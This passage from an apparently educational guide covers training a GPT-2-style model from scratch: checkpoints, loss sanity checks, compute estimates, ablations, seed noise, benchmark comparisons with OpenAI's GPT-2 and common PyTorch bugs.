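Every few hundred steps, the loop should also measure the loss on held-out text, which the model never trains on. The learner should split the documents into training and validation sets before cutting windows, because random windows from one file overlap. Held-out text is useful even if the model sees each training document only once. Such a model has little chance to memorise anything, so Giles Thomas, whose post on attention biases came up earlier, stopped using a validation set and instead marked as "best" the checkpoint (saved copy of the model) with the lowest recent training loss.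 Each stretch of training covers different text, so a low loss could just mean easy text. In the two longest runs described in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (Thomas, 2026), the final checkpoint did better on held-out text than the "best" one.

A checkpoint that can resume training must include the optimizer's two averages as well as the weights, which makes it about three times as large as the weights alone. The extra space is worth it because a run can crash partway through. One of Thomas's runs crashed after about 40 hours, and ulmentflam's *GPT-2 124M, trained from scratch on FineWeb (llm.mojo)* reports two hardware crashes in a single run. Thomas and ulmentflam both restarted from a checkpoint.

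### Checks before a long run

With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, an untrained model's first loss should be near $\ln 50{,}257 \approx 10.82$, the value for a uniform guess. Initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 give a loss of about 11, because the random logits are not quite equal. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, the first loss should be near 9.2. A much higher first loss usually means the initial weights are too large. PyTorch's embedding layer initializes its weights with a standard deviation of 1, so a model that also uses them as its unembedding will have a first loss in the hundreds.

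Next, the learner trains repeatedly on one small batch. CS336 recommends this as a first step with any new design, since a correct implementation should quickly bring the training loss close to zero. If it doesn't, the gradients probably aren't reaching some of the weights, or the learning rate is far off. The loss can't reach exactly zero if two windows have the same first token but different second tokens, because the model makes the same prediction for both at the first position.

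A model with no causal mask passes this test even more easily than a correct one, because it can attend to the tokens it is supposed to predict. The same is true of a model whose targets the learner forgot to shift, because it only has to repeat its input. The prefix test from the forward pass detects a missing mask, and printing one window with its targets shows whether the targets were shifted.

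### How large a model to train

CS336 runs most of its experiments on TinyStories, a collection of about 2.1 million simple children's stories. The model has four layers, vectors of 512 numbers, a context window of 256 tokens and about 17 million parameters. Its vocabulary has only 10,000 tokens. With GPT-2's full vocabulary, the token table alone would need 25.7 million parameters.

The full run uses 328 million tokens and takes 20 to 30 minutes on a B200, a data-centre GPU. For a laptop, the staff cut it to 41 million tokens and raise the target validation loss from 1.45 to 2.00. Their own laptop run reached 1.80, and its sample text is recognisably English but odd ("Sue had a tooth that she loved very much").

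CS336 gives two conflicting sets of timings for an Apple M4 Max laptop. The introduction gives under 5 minutes on the GPU, or about 30 on the CPU, to get reasonably fluent text. A later tip gives 36 minutes on the GPU and 1 hour 22 minutes on the CPU for the 41-million-token run. The shorter times are probably for a smaller run, and a standard estimate of the computation required supports this.

Multiplying an $m \times n$ matrix by an $n \times p$ matrix takes $2mnp$ operations, because each of the $mp$ results takes $n$ multiplications and $n$ additions. The forward pass therefore takes about 2 operations per weight per token. The backward pass computes two such products for each one in the forward pass, one for the gradient of the weights and one for the gradient of the layer's input, which adds about 4 more operations per weight per token. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens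 takes about $6ND$ operations.

The laptop run takes about $6 \times 17$ million $\times\ 41$ million, or $4.2 \times 10^{15}$, operations. Finishing in 36 minutes requires about 2 trillion operations per second. Finishing in 5 minutes would require 14 trillion per second, seven times the speed on the same machine, so a learner should plan for the longer time.

For a model the size of GPT-2 small and 10 billion tokens, the estimate is

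$$6 \times 124{,}439{,}808 \times 10^{10} \approx 7.5 \times 10^{18}$$

The estimate leaves out the attention scores, which add at most 15% with windows of 1,024 tokens. This run would take about six weeks at the laptop's 2 trillion operations per second, but less than a day on a rented graphics card. *gpt2-124m-fineweb*, by bardiaegz, reports 135,000 tokens per second on one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. At that rate, which is about 100 trillion operations per second, 10 billion tokens would take 21 hours.

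| Training text | Parameters | Tokens | Hardware | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 17 million | 41 million | M4 Max laptop, GPU | 36 min | Electricity |
| TinyStories | 17 million | 328 million | One B200 | 20–30 min | Not given |
| FineWeb-Edu | 124 million | 7.3 billion | One RTX 4090 | 15 h | $6 |
| DCLM | 124 million | 10 billion, four times over | Eight RTX 4090D | 13 h | $27 |

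bardiaegz did the 6-dollar run, and Zhang (2026) describes the 27-dollar one in *gpt2-124m-ckpt*. In the 2024 notes to his GPT-2 course, *build nanoGPT*, Karpathy wrote that a reproduction took about an hour and cost about 10 dollars on a larger rented machine. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that the largest GPT-2 cost OpenAI about 43,000 dollars to train in 2019, and his statement that he can now beat its score on a set of 22 tests for about 73 dollars.

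These prices don't include failed runs. Most learners should do their experiments on TinyStories, where a mistake wastes half an hour, and treat a 124-million-parameter run as optional.

### Learning rates and ablations

CS336 introduces the learning rate with a toy problem. The "model" is a 10 by 10 grid of weights, the loss is the average of their squares, and the optimizer is plain gradient descent with a step that shrinks over time. Each weight has a gradient of $0.02w$, so at step $t$, counting from 0, the update is

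$$w \leftarrow w\left(1 - \frac{0.02\,\alpha}{\sqrt{t+1}}\right)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the first step shrinks the weights by 2%, and with $\alpha = 10$, it shrinks them by 20%. With $\alpha = 100$, the first step multiplies every weight by -1, which leaves the loss unchanged. The next three steps multiply the weights by -0.41, -0.15 and 0, so the loss reaches 0 on the fourth step. With $\alpha = 1{,}000$, the first step multiplies the weights by -19 and the loss by 361, and the loss keeps growing for all ten steps that CS336 asks students to run.

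The best of the four rates is thus the largest one at which the loss doesn't diverge. CS336 asks students to test whether the same is true of their transformer, since folk wisdom is that the best learning rate is "at the edge of stability". They train the model at several rates, including at least one at which the loss diverges, and compare the loss curves. They then vary the batch size from 1 up to whatever fits in memory, retuning the learning rate where necessary because a batch size could otherwise look bad just because its learning rate was wrong.

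The ablations come next. An ablation removes or replaces one part of a model to find out what it contributes. CS336 has four:

- Remove all the normalisation layers, then look for a lower learning rate at which training is stable again.
- Put normalisation after each addition to the residual stream, as in the 2017 transformer.
- Remove all information about position.
- Replace the MLP's gated activation function, a newer design than GPT-2's GELU, with an ungated one.

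Thomas tried training an almost complete GPT-2 without LayerNorm. After about 100 steps, the loss rose to the level of an untrained model and stayed there for another 700 steps.

The position ablation is more surprising, because a model with a causal mask can in theory compute positions without being given them. A head that attends equally to every token the mask allows gives the first token a weight of 1 at position 1, 1/2 at position 2 and 1/3 at position 3. Later layers can read the position from how much the first token contributes to the head's output.

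In the MLP comparison, the gated MLP has three matrices and the ungated one has two, so at the same width the gated MLP would have 50% more parameters. To keep the comparison fair, CS336 makes the ungated MLP wider (2,048 instead of 1,344), which brings their parameter counts within 2% of each other. Otherwise students might credit the gate with an improvement that came from the extra parameters.

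CS336 requires students to keep a log of everything they try and to plot each loss curve against steps and elapsed time. It budgets two hours of B200 time for the learning-rate experiments and half an hour for each ablation. Someone who has built GPT-2 can run the first three ablations on their own code, with LayerNorm and the position-embedding table in place of CS336's newer equivalents.

### Telling an improvement from noise

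CS336 requires only one run of each ablation. If removing a part changes the loss by 0.02, the student can't tell whether changing only the random seed would have changed it as much. Thomas spent several months and a lot of rented computer time on this problem.

Thomas (2025), who had been working through Raschka's book, describes in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 28* how he trained his first base model in just over 48 hours on his own RTX 3090. The model had 163 million parameters, more than GPT-2 small because it didn't use weight tying, and he trained it on about 3.2 billion tokens of FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Its loss on a held-out part of FineWeb was 3.944, compared with 3.500 for OpenAI's GPT-2 small.

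Thomas wanted to close that gap without tying up his PC for two days per experiment. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32a* (2026), he first trained a new baseline on a rented machine with eight A100 GPUs, where a run took under three and a half hours. The baseline scored 3.692, an improvement he attributes to larger batches. He then made one change at a time.

The table below compares the results from Thomas's *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (2026) with his baseline and with the average of seven baseline runs. Negative differences are improvements.

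| Change | Loss | Against the baseline (3.692) | Against the average (3.674) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight tying | 3.874 | +0.182 | +0.200 |
| Weight decay from a Cerebras paper | 3.867 | +0.175 | +0.193 |
| Full 32-bit arithmetic | 3.679 | -0.013 | +0.005 |
| Gradient clipping | 3.678 | -0.014 | +0.004 |
| Attention biases | 3.669 | -0.023 | -0.005 |
| GPT-2's weight decay | 3.643 | -0.049 | -0.031 |
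| No dropout | 3.641 | -0.051 | -0.033 |
| Higher learning rate, with a schedule | 3.602 | -0.090 | -0.072 |

The average comes from runs that Thomas made to measure the noise. He first repeated the baseline with the same seed on another machine, more than a month after the original, and got bit-for-bit identical weights. He then trained six more copies with different seeds. Including the original, the seven losses range from 3.654 to 3.692, with a standard deviation of 0.012.

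The original baseline is the worst of the seven, so comparing against it made every change look better than it was. Measured against the average, the small gains from 32-bit arithmetic and gradient clipping disappear, and the gain from attention biases is well within the noise. Removing dropout and using GPT-2's weight decay each still help by about two and a half standard deviations, and the learning-rate change helps by nearly six.

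Thomas also tried to separate the effect of the initial weights from that of everything random during training. He concluded that the initial weights matter quite a lot and the rest very little, but this is less certain than it looks, partly because of an arithmetic error. He gives standard deviations of 0.0155 when both varied, 0.0087 when only the training randomness did, and 0.0121 when only the initial weights did. For the last two, he took the square root of the summed squared deviations without dividing by the number of runs. The usual formula for a sample gives 0.0190, 0.0061 and 0.0085. The initial weights may still matter more, but with three runs in each group, the gap between 0.0061 and 0.0085 is almost no evidence that they do.

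Weight tying removes 39 million parameters, which should make the model slightly worse. But CS336 warns that a tied model may also need smaller initial embedding weights, and Thomas left his unchanged. His poor result may therefore be due as much to bad initialization as to weight tying itself.

Gains from separate changes don't simply add together, either. Removing dropout and changing the learning rate improved the original baseline by a total of 0.141, which would bring it to 3.551. A rented run with a larger set of helpful changes reached only 3.578.

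Thomas then trained a model at home with the best settings. His single graphics card couldn't hold the large batches he had used on the rented machine, so in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32k* (2026), he used gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients from several small batches before each optimizer step. After 44 hours, the model had a loss of 3.538, close to GPT-2 small's 3.500. In his summary of the series, Thomas (2026) ranks changing the learning rate as the most effective change, followed by removing dropout.

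### Comparing a trained model with GPT-2

The 6-dollar model seems to be better than OpenAI's GPT-2 of this size. On held-out text from FineWeb-Edu, a part of FineWeb filtered for educational content, its loss is 3.08, while GPT-2's is about 3.29, so it gives the true next token about 23% more probability on average ($e^{0.21} \approx 1.23$). It was trained on 7.3 billion tokens, compared with an estimated 100 billion for GPT-2.

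On LAMBADA, however, it gets only 23% right, while GPT-2 gets 33%. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from a novel, which usually depends on something much earlier in the passage. The test has 5,153 passages, and bardiaegz puts the gap at 16 standard errors. Allowing for the sampling error in GPT-2's score as well reduces this to about 11, which still rules out chance.

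The two results are compatible because the validation text came from the same source as the training text. FineWeb-Edu contains almost no fiction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fiction makes up 2% of it, and that the new model has a loss of 3.05 on educational text and 4.5 on fiction, while GPT-2 has 3.29 on both. The new model's average is then

$$0.98 \times 3.05 + 0.02 \times 4.5 \approx 3.08$$

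The new model beats GPT-2 by 0.21 overall, but that average hardly reflects that it is far worse at fiction. GPT-2 was trained on WebText, OpenAI's unpublished collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, so comparing the two on FineWeb-Edu favors the new model, which was trained on that kind of text.

This is bardiaegz's own explanation, and it is probably right, though one run can't prove it. The proper test would be to train the same model on the same number of tokens from unfiltered FineWeb, then run LAMBADA again.

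A weaker claim from bardiaegz is that the model has a genuine edge over GPT-2 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with 48% against GPT-2's 44%. The 48% comes from a version trained further on about 60,000 conversations, and GPT-2 had no such training. Before that step the model scored 45%, a lead within the noise.

Zhang ran the same evaluation code on both models, after confirming that the handwritten model can load OpenAI's weights and produce logits that match to within 0.00007. The 27-dollar model scored about the same as GPT-2 on five multiple-choice tests, though both were clearly above chance on only two of them. Its perplexity on Wikipedia articles was worse, at 34.4 against 25.4. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the loss, so the loss differs by 0.30. Zhang attributes the gap to the training data and not to a lack of capability. That explanation is less convincing here than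 for LAMBADA, because OpenAI removed Wikipedia pages from WebText, the dataset GPT-2 was trained on.

Both models need to be tested with the same code, because even GPT-2's own score varies between pages. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a short description, GPT-2 small gets 29.6% on bardiaegz's page and 34.3% on Zhang's. The weights are the same, so the difference must come from how the two people ran the test. That difference is larger than the gap between GPT-2 and the new model on either page.

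Ratios of losses are also misleading. Saha, another learner, reports a validation loss of 3.40 against OpenAI's 3.29 and calls this a 97% match. The relevant measure is the difference of 0.11, which means Saha's model gives the true token about 10% less probability.

Some people skip the comparison. *Addendum*, from 2019, is a correction by someone who had tried to replicate GPT-2 with at least as much hardware as OpenAI and had assumed that the result was equally good. It was much worse, with a perplexity of 109.5 on LAMBADA compared with 8.6 for OpenAI's model.

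### A lower loss and worse answers

In 2026 Thomas wrote a GPT-2-style model again, this time from his notes, without looking at the book or his earlier code. He says in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 34b* (2026) that he used JAX instead of PyTorch to make sure he really was building it himself. After almost two days of training, the model had a loss of 3.419 on his FineWeb test text, lower than GPT-2 small's 3.500.

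It was also much worse than GPT-2 small at following instructions. Thomas tests this by training each model further on examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with answers, until its loss on held-out examples starts to rise. The model then answers test questions it hasn't seen. GPT-5.5, a commercial model, reads all the models' answers to a question together, in random order, and marks each one out of 100. These are some of the average marks that Thomas published after correcting a bug in the evaluation:

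| Model | Test loss | Average mark |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 medium | 3.231 | 42.4 |
| JAX, attention biases, no dropout | 3.419 | 18.1 |
| JAX, no attention biases, no dropout | 3.420 | 20.7 |
| JAX, no attention biases, dropout | 3.477 | 17.0 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | 3.500 | 26.1 |
| Best PyTorch model | 3.538 | 13.7 |
| First FineWeb model | 3.944 | 8.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu model | 4.167 | 17.3 |

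Thomas treats differences of a point or two as noise because the judge is stricter on some runs than others. This accounts only for variation in the judge, and different test questions or another round of fine-tuning could change the scores further. Still, GPT-2 small ranked second to GPT-2 medium both before and after the correction, and its lead of about 8 points over the model with the lowest loss is large.

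Part of the puzzle disappears when we examine the loss comparison as closely as we did bardiaegz's. Thomas trained his models on FineWeb and measured their loss on FineWeb, while GPT-2 was trained on different data. His models also have 163 million parameters to GPT-2's 124 million. A lead of 0.08 under those conditions doesn't show that his model is better, and Thomas thinks the result is a sign that OpenAI's weights are good.

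His own models show the same pattern. Among the twelve trained on ordinary FineWeb, a lower loss usually goes with a higher mark. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match and 0 if they are unrelated, is about 0.69. Adding the two FineWeb-Edu models cuts it to 0.34, because they have the highest losses but rank in the top half for instructions. So loss seems to predict the marks reasonably well for models with the same training data, and poorly otherwise.

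#### The causes he considered

Dropout during the original training was one candidate explanation, since people normally used dropout when GPT-2 was made and it might help a model generalise. Thomas had already trained one JAX model with dropout, and it scored lower than the version without it. He set the idea aside based on that one run.

Data quality was another possible explanation. OpenAI collected WebText from links in Reddit posts with at least 3 karma (roughly, upvotes), which may have filtered out some low-quality pages. The FineWeb-Edu models support this explanation. In April, Thomas (2026) had guessed in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32l* that the marks depend on how capable a model is and how much it knows. Educational pages presumably help with the second. He hasn't tested this directly, and nobody outside OpenAI has WebText.

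Thomas chose to test the amount of training first. He had followed a 2022 rule, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, that a fixed computing budget produces the best model with about 20 training tokens per parameter. For GPT-2 small, the rule would give 2.5 billion tokens, but he estimated that WebText alone has about 10 billion, and OpenAI may have gone through it some 42 times.

Thomas trained two more models on twice as many tokens as before. One saw 6.4 billion different tokens, and the other saw the usual 3.2 billion twice. He wrote down his predictions first:

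- Both models would have a lower loss than his earlier ones (90%), and the one with more varied text would do better (70%).
- Both would get higher marks for instructions than his earlier models (70%) but lower than GPT-2 small (90%).

The two losses were 3.325 and 3.326, far better than 3.419, but the difference between them was too small to be meaningful. The judge scored the models 18.8 and 18.5, compared with 17.5 for the most similar earlier model. When he ran the judge again, the scores were 18.5 and 19.5, compared with 18.3. Two of his older models still did better, and GPT-2 small scored 25.7. He called the result inconclusive.

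*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* gives some reason to doubt the idea anyway. Springer, Goyal and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. After instruction training, the version with 3 trillion tokens of original training did over 2% worse on several standard tests than the one with 2.3 trillion. The worse version had seen around 3,000 tokens per parameter. Thomas used only 39, so his models shouldn't have suffered. But GPT-2 small would be in the same range as OLMo if the estimate of 42 passes is right, and it is the model that learns to follow instructions better.

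In August, Thomas turned to dropout during fine-tuning. Until then he had fine-tuned each model with the dropout setting from its original training, because that seemed natural. He then read that researchers often add dropout at this stage, since models easily overfit small sets of examples.

### Habits for experimental work

This part of the exercise can teach the method Thomas followed in his experiments. He established a baseline before trying improvements, changed one thing at a time, and then checked whether his baseline was typical. Few learners will train seven copies of a 163-million-parameter model for that check, but on TinyStories, three baseline runs and three without position information take under four hours in total on the laptop in CS336's example. Safety experiments need the same check. If a training method lowers a model's rate of deceptive answers by two points, the researcher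 has to know how much that rate varies between seeds.

People also get into the habit of estimating how long a run will take, because a wrong guess can leave them with one that lasts six weeks. Fewer write down their predictions beforehand, but doing so takes five minutes and makes it harder to reinterpret a disappointing result.

The exercise is much less useful for learning to choose a question. CS336 specifies what students should remove and how to measure the effect, and researchers have known the rough results for years. Thomas did choose his own question, and his overtraining experiment shows how hard that is. If OpenAI used 100 billion tokens or more, doubling from 3.2 to 6.4 billion covers only a small part of the gap, so a failure to improve couldn't rule the idea out. Estimating how many tokens a decisive test would need might have saved him a week of computer time.

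It also doesn't teach anyone to judge whether a result is new. In a footnote, Thomas mentions a 2023 paper on training with limited data. According to its abstract, up to four passes over the same text lose little compared with fresh text. His two-pass model showed the same thing on test loss. He had read only the abstract and planned to read the rest at some point. That doesn't matter for practice, but a researcher would want to know about the earlier finding before starting a three-day run.

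## Common mistakes in the code and in the studying

The learner who logged nearly 60 hours on a transformer also described what went wrong. The finished model had to reach a loss near zero on a tiny training set, beat an untrained model, and still generate text token by token after being saved and reloaded.

A transformer with no causal mask can meet the first two goals. The third goal was much more useful because it exposed three bugs. Log entries labelled "debugging inference" (inference means running a trained model) total 5 hours and 45 minutes. Each bug took roughly two hours to find, though a test of a few lines would have caught any of them.

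### Bugs in the 60-hour attempt

In the 2017 model, each of the 8 attention heads multiplies all 512 entries of a vector by its own 512-by-64 matrices. The learner had earlier assumed, because 8 × 64 = 512, that each head receives only 64 of the entries, with the first head taking entries 0 to 63, the second taking 64 to 127, and so on. Fused code does cut vectors into pieces of 64, but only after the multiplication, when each piece already depends on the whole vector.

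The wrong version runs and gives an output of the right shape. The learner found the mistake by reading an illustrated explanation, then rewrote the attention layers. A quick test is to change the last entry of an input vector and check that the first head's query changes. The parameter count would also be wrong. In GPT-2 small, twelve 64-by-64 query matrices have 49,152 weights per layer instead of the correct 589,824.

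In the first of the three inference bugs, the learner trained the model without a mask but generated text with one. An unmasked model can get a very low training loss by copying the next token, but during generation there is no next token to copy.

A model trained without a mask does well on a whole target text but fails when it generates token by token. The learner usually responded to this pattern by looking for the fault in the generation code, but in this case the fault is in the training code.

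The prefix test from the forward pass would have caught this, provided it called the model in the same way as the training loop. Karpathy's *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019) suggests using gradients for the same purpose:

```python
x0 = torch.randn(2, 6, 768, requires_grad=True)
x = x0
for p in blocks:
    x = block(x, p)
x[0, 2].sum().backward()
print(x0.grad.abs().sum(-1))      # [2, 6]
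```

Position 2 of the first text may depend only on positions 0 to 2 of that text, so three of the twelve printed numbers should be nonzero and the other nine exactly zero. The test also catches code that mixes up the texts in a batch, for example by using `view` where it needs a transpose. Karpathy has run into this bug several times and says the network typically still trains, because it learns to ignore the other texts. The code above stops before the final LayerNorm because, with its initial scale and shift, LayerNorm's outputs always add up to zero. The gradient of their sum would be about zero everywhere, making the test useless.

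Next, the learner found that the saved file lacked most of the model's weights. PyTorch registers a layer when the programmer assigns it to the model, but it doesn't search ordinary Python lists, which is where the learner had put the layers:

```python
self.blocks = [Block() for _ in range(12)]                 # not registered
self.blocks = nn.ModuleList([Block() for _ in range(12)])  # registered
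```

Loading such a file into a new model raises no error, because the new model's state dict is missing the same names as the file. The unregistered layers keep their random initial weights.

Layers kept in a plain Python list don't train with the usual code, although the learner thought they had at least been doing that, as a reply in the forum thread *Is it mandatory to add modules to ModuleList to access its parameters* explains. `model.parameters()` leaves them out, so the optimizer never updates them, and `model.to("cuda")` doesn't move them to the graphics card. The loss can still fall, because the embeddings train while the blocks stay random. The documentation for PyTorch's *ModuleList* confirms that it registers the layers it holds. Counting parameters is again the shortest test, since GPT-2 small with its blocks in a plain list has 39,385,344 parameters instead of 124,439,808.

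The last of the three bugs was in the position encoding. The code received a grid of shape [1, 100], one text of 100 tokens, and looped over the 1 instead of the 100. This is an easy mistake in Python because `len(tokens)` and `for t in tokens` both use the first axis, which is the batch. The same loop works on a single text with no batch axis. Filling the grid with one repeated token, as in the earlier check on embeddings, exposes the bug because the rows come out wrong.

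The masking and position bugs may both have happened because training and testing each had their own code for preparing the input. The log suggests this duplication, since it has a separate entry for adding position encoding to the script that tests the trained model. It is safer to write one function that turns tokens into logits and have both scripts call it.

One smaller mistake was confusing `torch.cat`, which joins two [6, 64] tensors into one of [12, 64], with `torch.stack`, which makes [2, 6, 64]. Printing every shape from the embeddings to the output helped. In *Transformer Lens*, a programmer with little Python experience describes forgetting to clear the gradients between steps while working through an interpretability tutorial. To test for that, the learner can run the loop's clearing and backward steps twice on the same batch, with dropout off and no optimizer step in between.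 The gradients should be the same both times, but if the code doesn't clear them, the second set will be twice as large as the first.

### A saved model that kept changing

Bugs in evaluation code can survive longer, since the model works and the scores look plausible. Thomas had one in the instruction-following test from the previous section. When the validation loss rose after an epoch (a full pass through the Alpaca examples), his code was supposed to go back to the weights from the epoch before. To keep those weights, he ran this line after every improvement:

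```python
last_params = model.state_dict()
```

The line doesn't copy the weights because, as with the reference weights earlier, a state dict shares memory with its model. `last_params` therefore changed whenever the optimizer updated the model. At the end, the code loaded the model's current weights back into it, which had no effect, so the judge graded answers from a model that had trained for one epoch too many.

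Inkawhich (2018), in *Saving and Loading Models*, one of PyTorch's official tutorials, warns about this bug and gives the fix, `deepcopy(model.state_dict())`. In the forum thread *How can I save best model state_dict during training?*, another programmer noticed it because a function that should have returned the best model always returned the last one. Thomas learned of his from ChatGPT, which he had asked to check a draft blog post. One more evaluation after restoring the weights would have caught it:

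```python
model.load_state_dict(last_params)
model.eval()
assert abs(val_loss(model) - last_val_loss) < 1e-4
```

While fixing the bug, Thomas noticed that the code measured validation loss on only five batches, and changed it to use the whole validation set. Karpathy's recipe recommends the same for test loss. Thomas then ran all 16 models again. These are some of the results:

| Model | Epochs | Average mark | Rank |
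|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 medium | 2 → 2 | 41.6 → 42.4 | 1 → 1 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | 2 → 2 | 26.7 → 26.1 | 2 → 2 |
| JAX, no attention biases, no dropout | 3 → 5 | 14.7 → 20.7 | 11 → 3 |
| JAX, no attention biases, dropout | 4 → 7 | 12.9 → 17.0 | 15 → 8 |
| Best PyTorch model | 4 → 4 | 17.8 → 13.7 | 6 → 11 |
| First FineWeb model | 7 → 7 | 13.7 → 8.9 | 13 → 16 |

The ranking of Thomas's own 14 models changed a lot, with a rank correlation of only about 0.55 between the old and new orders. The copying bug can't explain the biggest jumps. It affected which weights the code restored, not when training stopped, and the two JAX models that rose most also trained for longer the second time. The fuller validation set may have caused the longer training. Thomas also suspects, from a vague memory, that he gave these models the wrong dropout setting the first time.

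The two PyTorch models in the table trained equally long both times, so the bug is a more likely cause of their lower scores. Thomas tentatively guesses that the extra epoch had been helping them. Whatever the cause, his main finding stood, with GPT-2 small leading his best model by 6.0 points before the changes and 5.4 after.

### Comparing with PyTorch's layers

Hobbhahn's difficulties were mostly with the parts around the model. One was the need to copy weights across before comparing a handwritten layer with PyTorch's. Setting the same random seed for both doesn't reliably replace this step, because the two layers may draw their numbers in a different order or from a different distribution. For the fused attention layout, with `W_O` as a single [768, 768] matrix, the copying looks like this:

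```python
ref = torch.nn.MultiheadAttention(768, 12, batch_first=True)
with torch.no_grad():
    ref.in_proj_weight.copy_(W_qkv.T)     # [2304, 768]
    ref.in_proj_bias.copy_(b_qkv)
    ref.out_proj.weight.copy_(W_O.T)      # [768, 768]
    ref.out_proj.bias.copy_(b_O)
    out, _ = ref(x, x, x, attn_mask=later)
```

Several details here could make correct code seem wrong, as happened to Hobbhahn. PyTorch stores these matrices with the output dimension first, which is why the code transposes them. Without `batch_first=True`, PyTorch treats [2, 6, 768] as six texts of two tokens. In this layer, a mask value of true blocks a position, but in PyTorch's `scaled_dot_product_attention` it allows the position.

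He also found preparing text much less intuitive than preparing images, and thought that libraries such as Hugging Face's solve much of the problem. Even with a ready-made tokenizer, it's worth turning one batch back into text immediately before it enters the model. Karpathy writes that looking at the data at this point has saved him more times than he can count.

### Correct code for a wrong idea

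The learner who kept the 60-hour log found one kind of error especially hard, where the code did what the learner intended but the learner had misunderstood the model. The sliced embeddings were one such error, and the log may contain another. After reading two illustrated explanations, the learner changed the code so that all the encoder's blocks shared one feed-forward network, which GPT-2 calls the MLP. In the 2017 design, each layer has its own MLP, shared by all positions in that layer. The learner doesn't list this change as a mistake and may have reversed it later.

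If the learner had written a test for the shared MLP, it would probably have checked that every block used the same weights, and it would have passed. *Executable Examples for Programming Problem Comprehension* (Wrenn and Krishnamurthi, 2019) points out that tests can't reveal a misunderstanding if the student based both the tests and the program on it. Such misunderstandings are common in teaching programming. *Conceptual Mutation Testing for Student Programming Misconceptions* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies in which students misread a task and solved the wrong problem.

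Wrenn and Krishnamurthi built a tool that checks a student's examples before the student writes any code. It runs them against the instructor's correct programs, which should pass, and against deliberately wrong ones, which should fail. In their illustration, a student who has to compute a median gives three examples: the median of 1 is 1, the median of 1, 2, 3 is 2, and the median of 2, 4, 3, 1 is 2.5. All three are right, but only two of the four wrong programs fail them. The examples would also be right for the mean. An example such as 1, 2, 9, with a median of 2 and a mean of 4, would distinguish the median from the mean.

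A transformer test likewise needs an expected answer from somebody else's correct model and an input for which the likely misunderstandings give different answers. OpenAI's weights meet the first requirement. Loading them would also have exposed both of the errors above, because a 768-row matrix does not fit a head that accepts only 64 entries, and a model with one shared MLP cannot hold the weights of twelve.

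Learners who avoid reading existing code can still make this comparison, because they can run a finished model without opening its source. The comparison would have been harder for the translation model in the log, because GPT-2 couldn't serve as its reference.

### Mistakes in studying

Typing along with a video is a poor guide to what the learner can do alone, even though it feels productive. *Easier Seen Than Done* (Kardas and O'Brien, 2018) reports six experiments on learning by watching, with 2,225 people. In one, people rated, from 1 to 7, their chances of pulling a tablecloth out from under a set of dishes. Those who saw a video of the trick once gave an average of 3.12, and those who saw it 20 times gave 3.91. Spending longer on written instructions did not significantly change the ratings. In other experiments, including ones with darts and an online game, repeated watching raised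 people's predictions of how they would do but not their performance.

These people only watched, and most of the skills were physical. Someone who types Karpathy's code as he explains it does more than watch, so the effect may be smaller. But Karpathy still makes all the decisions, such as which axes to swap and when to apply the mask. Typing along also reproduces whatever the teacher left out. The tutorial code in *Code for my blog post* omits masked attention to keep the implementation clean, as its notes say. A learner who misses the note and trains the model to predict the next token will get one that copies its input.

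The check is again to write attention in an empty file, this time with only the list of input shapes. The output should match the earlier version's to about five decimal places. If the learner gets stuck, the line where it happens shows which part of the video to rewatch.

Passing supplied tests can give a similar false confidence. In *Transformer Lens*, the tutorial's tests caught most of the programmer's mistakes, which is a good reason to use them. However, a learner can also swap axes at random until a test passes. A better sign of understanding is being able to predict what happens when a line disappears. The learner writes down a prediction, deletes the line and runs the code. Here are some to try:

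| Deleted from the code | Effect |
|---|---|
| The causal mask, in every block | The last position's vector is unchanged after the first block but changes from the second block on, because the earlier positions it attends to have changed |
| The position table | A text made of one repeated token gets the same logits at every position |
| The key biases | None, apart from rounding |
| The value biases, in one layer | That layer's attention output shifts by the same vector at every position |
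| `opt.zero_grad()` | Each step also uses gradients from earlier batches |

Anyone who gets one of these wrong has found a line they can't yet explain, even if all the tests pass.

Another mistake is to work on speed too early. Hobbhahn and his girlfriend began with very small transformers to make training quick, but the models were too small. Making them bigger hardly slowed training, because most of the computation was in the final layer that produces the logits. With GPT-2's vocabulary and vectors of 128 numbers, that layer takes about 6.4 million multiplications per token, and each block takes about 0.2 million. Going from four blocks to eight adds only 11% to the total.

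Optimising code can take longer than the time it saves. Doubling the speed of CS336's 36-minute laptop run saves 18 minutes, so three hours spent on optimisation would be recovered only after ten runs. Karpathy writes the slow version with loops first, then replaces one loop at a time, checking that the result stays the same.

Setup can also take far more time than it should. The programmer in *Transformer Lens* wanted to understand Python environments, so they started from an empty project and experimented with two package managers, Conda and Poetry. Copying the tutorial's environment would have avoided most of the problems, and the programmer decided to study environments separately in future. The end of the first evening is a reasonable deadline for loading GPT-2 and printing its logits. A learner who misses it should copy the tutorial's environment or use a hosted notebook, which runs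 in the browser with PyTorch already installed.

Some people keep repeating the exercise because they don't feel ready for anything else. Nanda has warned that newcomers easily overestimate how much general preparation they need. He tells them to move on when they're in doubt and come back when they notice a gap. After the basics, he recommends two to four weeks of small research projects that take one to five days each. Writing the model a second time is still worthwhile, but before writing it a third time, the learner should be able to name something new that the attempt would test. Otherwise, they should start one of those projects.

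## What the exercise teaches for interpretability

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) compares mechanistic interpretability to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

Nanda and Smith argue that interpretability requires a knowledge of the architecture that is often unnecessary in other machine learning work. For example, a researcher can't define how much one attention head contributed to an answer without knowing whether the outputs of heads add or multiply. Several of the field's standard methods are little more than rearrangements of the forward pass, so a learner who has written a forward pass can derive them.

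### Splitting a prediction into contributions

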